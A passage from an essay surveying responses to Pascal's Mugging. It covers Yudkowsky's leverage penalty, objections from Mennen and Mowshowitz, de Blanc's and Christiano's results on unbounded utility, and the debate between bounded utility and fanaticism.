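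Yudkowsky thought this less stupid than refusing, but he found it "overly clever" and said it made him nervous. The listener acts sensibly while holding a belief that nobody could sensibly hold after seeing the sky open. Similarly, the physicist would work hard to protect the future described in her colleague's equations while insisting that the equations were false. If a probability is supposed to express what you think is true, the repair fixes the decision but leaves the belief unchanged.

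### Changing the prior when the evidence arrives

In his account of what he himself would do, Yudkowsky also begins by refusing to pay on the ordinary street. He accepts that this commits him to a credence of about 1/3^^^3 or less, because anything much higher would let the stranger's offer dominate his decisions. The stranger asks whether he could really make 3^^^3 statements and expect to be wrong only once. Yudkowsky says he could not, but he can't raise the probability of every strange claim to allow for his own fallibility, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

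When the sky opens, Yudkowsky says "You turned into a cat", which he describes as a private joke. He hands over the five dollars, asks whether he can pay another twenty for some other requests, and is ready to hear why his prior was wrong. If you gave something a probability of 10^-100 and then saw evidence for it of 10^10 to one, multiplying the prior by the likelihood ratio would leave you at 10^-90. Yudkowsky thinks you should instead suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that you got the prior wrong. A reasoner with well-calibrated priors should not meet evidence that misleading until they are "ten billion days old".

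The stranger has a clever answer. The two of them have only imagined the hole in the sky, but Yudkowsky has admitted that it would make him take the offer seriously. No evidence can have a ratio above 10^(10^26), so his prior must already be at least about 10^(-10^26). Multiplied by 3^^^3, this makes the offer irresistible now, before anything has happened. (With the corrected ceiling, the implied prior would be even higher.)

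Yudkowsky concedes that his beliefs are incoherent and defends the incoherence as a result of limited computing power. Suppose you give a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true because you can't tell whether it follows from your axioms. Someone then shows you a lemma that very probably follows from them and clearly implies the statement. You now give 90% to the lemma and the statement both being true, which is more than you first gave the statement alone. You have learned something about what your axioms implied all along. You could likewise learn from a real hole in the sky that your reasoning about priors was mistaken, but the stranger has to produce the hole and can't just ask you to imagine it.

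This is closer to how a sane person would behave than either of the other responses, and it would let the physicist accept the equations. But it is not yet a rule. Yudkowsky admitted that it was "formally a tad underspecified", and he didn't say how strong the evidence must be or what prior should replace the old one. Without these details, an agent could revise its prior so readily that it is open to the mugger again, or so rarely that it is a Muggle.

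### Adding a penalty for complexity

The leverage penalty also has a defect when the stranger offers no evidence. If your credence is exactly 1/3^^^3, paying him five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is a good bargain. In Yudkowsky's example, the listener haggles and gets him to save 3^^^3/500 people for a penny. The credence is then 500/3^^^3, so the expected gain is again one life, and the listener pays the penny.

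The total also fails to converge. A 1/N chance of saving N people is worth one life, and so is a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1. There is no end to such possibilities, so together they are worth infinitely many lives. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty from the Solomonoff prior. For a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe and puts X lives in your hands, the expected number of lives is roughly

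2^-K × (1/X) × X = 2^-K

These terms have a finite sum, because the complexity weights of all the hypotheses sum to at most 1. The leverage penalty cancels the number of lives, however large, and the complexity penalty makes the stranger's story worth much less than one life.

But the combination also makes the listener harder to persuade. If the Matrix Lord story takes a million bits to describe, evidence of a billion to one raises the expected gain from 10^-301,030 lives to only 10^-301,021. An agent that only updated on that ratio would refuse to pay five dollars even as it watched the sky burn. It would pay only if the stranger had about a million bits of evidence or a much simpler story, or if it were willing to revise its prior.

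One reader called the scheme a "kludge", and another argued that probabilities should change only for reasons to do with what the world is like, never because a calculation of value has gone wrong. Hanson's argument largely meets that standard, since it relies on counting positions in a world, regardless of how good or bad the results would be. Yudkowsky's other motive, wanting the sums to converge, does not obviously meet it.

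Yudkowsky asked whether any reality could make both penalties literally correct, and he found one that might. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematically possible universe exists. Suppose each universe has an amount of reality that halves with every extra bit in its program, and that this amount is split equally among its causal nodes. Each node in a universe of 3^^^3 nodes then gets 1/3^^^3 of that universe's share. Yudkowsky called this quantity "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, himself included, would mistake the phrase for an explanation. This shows at most that the two penalties are consistent with each other. It is not evidence that we live in such a multiverse, and he did not claim that we do.

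Yudkowsky presented the combined penalty as his best current idea for an AI's prior, but called the proposal "recent and weak even by my standards". He first described the problem as "semi-open", then changed this to "wide-open" after a reader objected that even if the proposal was right and nobody could find a flaw in it, people would still need arguments strong enough to justify building it into an AI.

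Another reader imagined a world where vast numbers of simulated people each see a floating tag marking them as simulated. Seeing no tag might then be strong enough evidence about your position to cancel the leverage penalty, whatever its size. Yudkowsky replied that this did sound like a problem. Hanson agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic difficulty, but expected people to soon come up with more scenarios that would upset the solution.

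## Later cases against the leverage penalty

Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* began posting such scenarios in its comments. One reader imagined a woman named Catherine winning a lottery on a planet of 3^^^3 people. Her chance of winning is 1/3^^^3, as small as the credences the leverage penalty produces, but winning gives her no power over anybody. Someone had to win, so it seems absurd that the winner could never believe she had won.

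An official asks Catherine for her identity card. On this planet, one person in 3^^3, or about 7.6 trillion, dresses up as a lottery official that day as a prank and runs off with somebody's card. That makes about 3^^^3/3^^3 false officials and one real one, so her credence that this official is real should be about 3^^3/3^^^3. She keeps the card and never collects the prize. In a lottery with ten million players, pranks at the same rate would be so rare that the winner could hand over the card without worrying. The commenter concluded that the penalty is a ratio of true claims to false ones. If so, Catherine's doubt comes from the number of people who could be mistaken in the same way, not from the size of the prize.

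The reader who had asked about passers-by, who have no leverage, pictured a few of them stepping forward to help. Calmer bystanders then hold them back, because anyone who interferes becomes 3^^^3 times less likely to succeed. One proposal in the thread penalized locations instead of leverage. Picking out a typical person among N takes about log2 N bits, so a prior that halves with every bit gives that person a probability of about 1/N. Under this proposal too, a bystander has to be nearly as skeptical as the listener. The lottery's inventor agreed that the crowd and the listener should have the same credence, but thought the ratio of true to false claims explained this without a location penalty.

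A complexity penalty that measures location in bits could also be too small for the person it is meant to restrain, because the position "the person everyone else depends on" may be easy to describe. Hanson's counting argument avoids this problem by giving every position equal weight.

Another reader proposed a case in which the mugger offers you a single moment of pleasure, 3^^^3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. If the penalty counts other people, it does not apply here, just as it does not apply to Bostrom's offer of happy days to Pascal himself. One reply was that a brain would need 3^^^3 atoms' worth of hardware, or at least that much background computation, to feel such pleasure. The reader objected that atoms and computations are not people, but withdrew the objection when someone pointed to Yudkowsky's version of the penalty, which counts causal nodes. That version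 works only if more intense pleasure always takes more computation. A Matrix Lord could claim that it does not in the outer universe, and counting nodes would then give no reason to doubt the offer.

### Mennen's copies

In December 2017 Alex Mennen, a LessWrong contributor, argued that the leverage penalty was neither the real reason people refuse to pay nor a good one. He blamed the assumption that n copies of a happy planet are n times as good as one, which he called the Linear Utility Hypothesis. His example was a choice between a certain future of 10^100 long and happy lives and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen thought almost everyone would turn it down. The probabilities are ordinary, so doubts about tiny credences cannot explain the refusal. When a commenter suggested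 that extinction might be much worse than zero, Mennen answered that large enough populations would outweigh any fixed penalty for extinction.

Mennen also doubted that anyone's credence is really as low as the penalty prescribes. Suppose the sky has opened and the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth, some other unlikely claim is also true. Later a third party offers you a bet on that claim at good odds. You would probably be tempted to take it, but a person whose credence in the mugger was still near 1/3^^^3 would treat the mugger's tip as worthless.

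Mennen sided with the stranger in Yudkowsky's dialogue on the question of imagined evidence. If you would give the mugger one chance in 1,000 of telling the truth after seeing the sky open, and you think there is one chance in 10^12 of ever seeing it, you should already give him at least about one chance in 10^15. Yudkowsky had cited limited computing power as his reason for waiting to update until the hole in the sky was real. Mennen replied that anyone who has worked through the thought experiment has already done the computing.

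Mennen's other argument used updateless decision theory, in which you follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything about your own situation. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a disguised Matrix Lord will approach one of them and kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. Under this hypothesis, one of your copies will meet him, so you need not assume that you are that copy, and the leverage penalty does not apply. A policy of paying would save nearly 3^^^3 lives if the hypothesis were true.

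Critics pointed out that impostors multiply along with the copies. A world of the same size with no Matrix Lords is far more probable, and in it perhaps one copy in 10^10 loses five dollars to a liar. Those losses also grow in proportion to 3^^^3 and outweigh the benefit. Mennen accepted this in a follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, but noted that one could respond with a world of (3^^^3)^2 copies, in which 3^^^3 of them meet real Matrix Lords. The critic can then fill a world of that size with impostors, and so on. Asking whether to pay is like asking for the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which is 0 or 1 depending on where you stop. Mennen had earlier thought linear utility implied that you should pay, but now concluded that it gave no coherent answer.

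Mennen's own answer was that utility is bounded. On this view, some probabilities are so small that you would not give up five dollars for such a chance at any outcome, however good.

### Mowshowitz's policy

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to both Yudkowsky and Mennen that December. He gave the stranger's original story a credence far above five in a googolplex but still refused to pay until the sky opened. He called the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that people adopt because they hold their values fixed and so must adjust the probabilities until the multiplication gives a sane answer.

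His own reason for refusing was that if people paid anyone who named a large enough number, more people would name large numbers. Similarly, robbers carry guns instead of bananas because people hand over money to a man with a gun. But paying a being who can tear open the sky does not reward fraud, because he has easier ways to get five dollars.

A commenter objected that these considerations all concern ordinary losses in the real world, and that 3^^^3 lives outweigh any number of frauds unless you have already made your credence in the Matrix Lord tiny. Mowshowitz answered that people in the other simulated worlds, and the Matrix Lords themselves, reason much as he does, so his policy has enormous effects of its own. He also accepted some inconsistency because his computing power is limited. But his answer puts vast stakes on both sides, which leads back to Mennen's alternating sum. It also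 doesn't help with the dark-energy equations in Yudkowsky's other scene, where nobody is asking for money.

### De Blanc's theorem

The alternating sum was not an accident of Mennen's example. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a broad class of agents cannot calculate an expected utility at all. He modeled the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns another (the outcome). The agent has tried only finitely many actions. The theorem has three conditions:

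- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- Each of these has a positive probability, and some computable function of the hypothesis's place in a list of programs gives a positive floor for that probability.
- The size of the agent's utility, positive or negative, has no limit, and it is always at least as great as that of some computable function that also has no limit.

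The expected utility of every untried action is then undefined. For a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

The proof considers the first n programs, each run on an untried action, and defines B(n) as the largest output of those that halt. No computable function stays above B(n) forever, because a program could use such a function to produce a still larger output, and that program would itself be somewhere on the list. For each program that sets a new maximum, there is a hypothesis that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then yields an outcome with utility at least as large as the program's output. The second condition keeps the hypothesis's probability from shrinking as fast as B grows. Infinitely many terms in the sum of probability times utility are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum cannot converge.

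De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. It assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, which de Blanc compared to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. He listed several ways to avoid the result, including an uncomputable utility function and a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggested that bounded utility might be the simplest.

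A leverage penalty that covered every kind of value would also avoid the theorem's conclusion, because it would break the second condition. It would divide each probability by the stake, and the stakes grow faster than any computable function, so the probabilities would have no computable lower bound. The theorem therefore does not refute the penalty, but it shows how quickly a prior's probabilities must fall as the stakes grow to have the same effect.

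The theorem doesn't depend on a mugger. The troublesome hypotheses are part of the sum whether or not anyone mentions them, so ignoring strangers doesn't avoid the problem. A comment on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* also locates the problem in the calculation itself rather than in the prospect of giving your money away. Keeping the five dollars doesn't help either, because you could donate it to a charity that tries to prevent human extinction. One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* thought this more likely to produce 3^^^3 units of good than paying the mugger. An agent with unbounded utility would have to compare chances like these even when making ordinary purchases.

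*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that, even with convergence, an idealized agent may have no best policy unless its utility function is continuous. Continuity means roughly that differences matter less and less the further in the future they occur. In the paper's counterexample, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

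### A lottery better than itself

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the trouble does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. His *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* needs only preferences among lotteries. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, so that you would always trade a prize for a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. Now take a lottery with these chances:

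| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/3 |
| First prize | 1/3 |
| Second prize | 1/6 |
| Third prize | 1/12 |
| Each later prize | half the one before |

A lottery might give a 1/3 chance of nothing, a 1/3 chance of the first prize, a 1/6 chance of the second, a 1/12 chance of the third, and so on. We can improve every outcome by replacing nothing with the first prize, and each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize. The chance of nothing is then half of 2/3, which is 1/3. The first prize has the 1/3 chance that nothing had, and each later prize has half the old chance of the prize before it, which is the chance it started with. The result is the original lottery, so if improving every outcome makes a lottery better, this lottery is better than itself.

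Of the possible responses, Christiano liked only giving up unbounded utility. If you refuse to compare infinitely good lotteries, you won't care about an extra dollar in every possible world. If you ignore small probabilities, mixing lotteries can reverse your preferences even when there are only finitely many outcomes. If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a still weaker principle fails, because a mixture of lotteries that are each better than some outcome can be worse than that outcome. He suggested that anyone still committed to unbounded utility should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

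A commenter who called himself Nate thought the proof assumed, without saying so, that you can spread credence over infinitely many prizes in this way. Something like a leverage penalty might forbid that. He also thought the puzzle arose with finite numbers, and he distinguished "cosmically" large ones such as 10^100 from "mathematically" large ones such as 3^^^3. A utility function capped at 3^^^3 is bounded, but that doesn't explain why thoughts of 3^^^3 people shouldn't dictate your decisions. He wanted to know how you could learn that so many people depended on you.

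Christiano asked why you could not learn it the same way you might learn of 10^100 future people. Nate agreed that the same process would work, and Christiano replied that this was hard to reconcile with a leverage penalty. He offered a milder explanation that resembles the lottery with the pranksters. A world where 3^^^3 people depend on a few decisions would probably also contain about 3^^^3 people who wrongly believed that those decisions were theirs. Their wasted sacrifices would together be comparable to the real stake, so you need ordinary evidence before acting on such a belief. This leads to sensible decisions without a special prior, but it assumes that the number of mistaken people grows as fast as the value at stake, which is false in the case of the single moment of intense pleasure.

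### Reckless or timid

Philosophers reached a similar impasse. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that on your deathbed God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has only about a 2 × 10^-22 chance of working, and you die that night.

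If you endorse the final ticket, you are what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, willing to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. If you stop trading at some point, you are timid, because you pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If you do neither, you must say that every trade was an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) concludes that people can do without formal decision theory when the values become huge, as they did for most of history. This view is easy to accept, but it gives no rule for where the theory stops working.

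The leverage penalty doesn't help in the deathbed case, where the probabilities are given, but the mugger's story comes with no probability. One defender of a "dogmatic" prior on the Effective Altruism Forum uses this difference to argue that you may have to be reckless when you know the odds, but in practice you hardly ever do, so you can start from a prior on which effects are rarer in proportion to their size. You would still take long shots that you have good reason to believe in, such as voting in a close election. With N voters, your vote has about a 1/N chance of deciding a result that affects about N people.

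The obvious objection is that this argument reasons backwards, from the decision you want to the beliefs that would justify it. The defender replied that all learning starts from a similar assumption. If a coin lands heads 99 times, but you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, you should still think heads and tails are equally likely on the last toss. To expect heads, you must have favored simple patterns before seeing any evidence. A critic answered that many other starting biases would also let you learn, so usefulness alone cannot show which one is right. That seems correct, and it means the dogmatic prior is permitted but not required.

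### Where to put the bound

Bounded utility is a form of timidity, and it has problems of its own. Suppose a coin toss will bring you one day of happiness on heads and a trillion days of torture for everyone on tails. If the value of a trillion days of torture is already close to the worst possible, you might accept eternal torture on tails in return for a second happy day on heads. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) discusses another problem, which Beckstead and Thomas had raised. If total value has a limit, the worth of a gamble can depend on how much good exists in places and times that you cannot affect, because that determines how close the total is to the limit.

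In October 2025 a LessWrong post called *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defended bounded utility with an argument from the philosopher Vann McGee. McGee constructed an endless series of bets, each favorable by itself, that together guarantee a loss to anyone with unbounded utility. The post concedes that nobody can make infinitely many bets, and it relies more on introspection. When its author imagines an ever better world, the improvements seem to approach a limit, whether they involve more people or one extremely happy person. One commenter preferred to keep utility unbounded and restrict the prior. For example, if each planet is worth one unit and the chance of exactly n planets is 2^-n, the expected value is only 2. The author replied that a prior that gives large numbers so little probability would be very strange.

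Another commenter asked where the limit would be. A modest limit looks like a failure to care about large numbers of people, while one near 3^^^3 makes no practical difference. The author put the limit far, but not wildly far, above any hopes for humanity's future.

How low the limit on utility must be depends on your credence in the mugger. At Mennen's illustrative 10^-15, you can refuse him only if no outcome is worth more than 10^15 times as much as five dollars. That is $5 quadrillion, or $625,000 for each of eight billion living people, with nothing left for future generations. At the million-bit prior of 10^-301,030, the limit could be higher than anyone would ever need. So someone who adopts bounded utility still has to decide how improbable the Matrix Lord is.

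There is no agreed cutoff for probabilities either. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, also from October 2025, asks at what probability or value you should start ignoring a gamble, and lists a drawback of each answer. One option is to have no threshold and pay whenever multiplying probability by value favors it. In April 2026, a LessWrong post on whether stable agents must maximize expected utility still cited Christiano's results.

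A cutoff for tiny probabilities would miss some arguments of the same form as the Matrix Lord reply. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) quotes the claim that a model with extremely high stakes can dominate your decisions at 1% credence, even if you give 99% to a model with low stakes. In the Matrix Lord reply, other physics takes the place of the high-stakes model. The cutoff would not exclude the quoted argument, because 1% is not a tiny probability.
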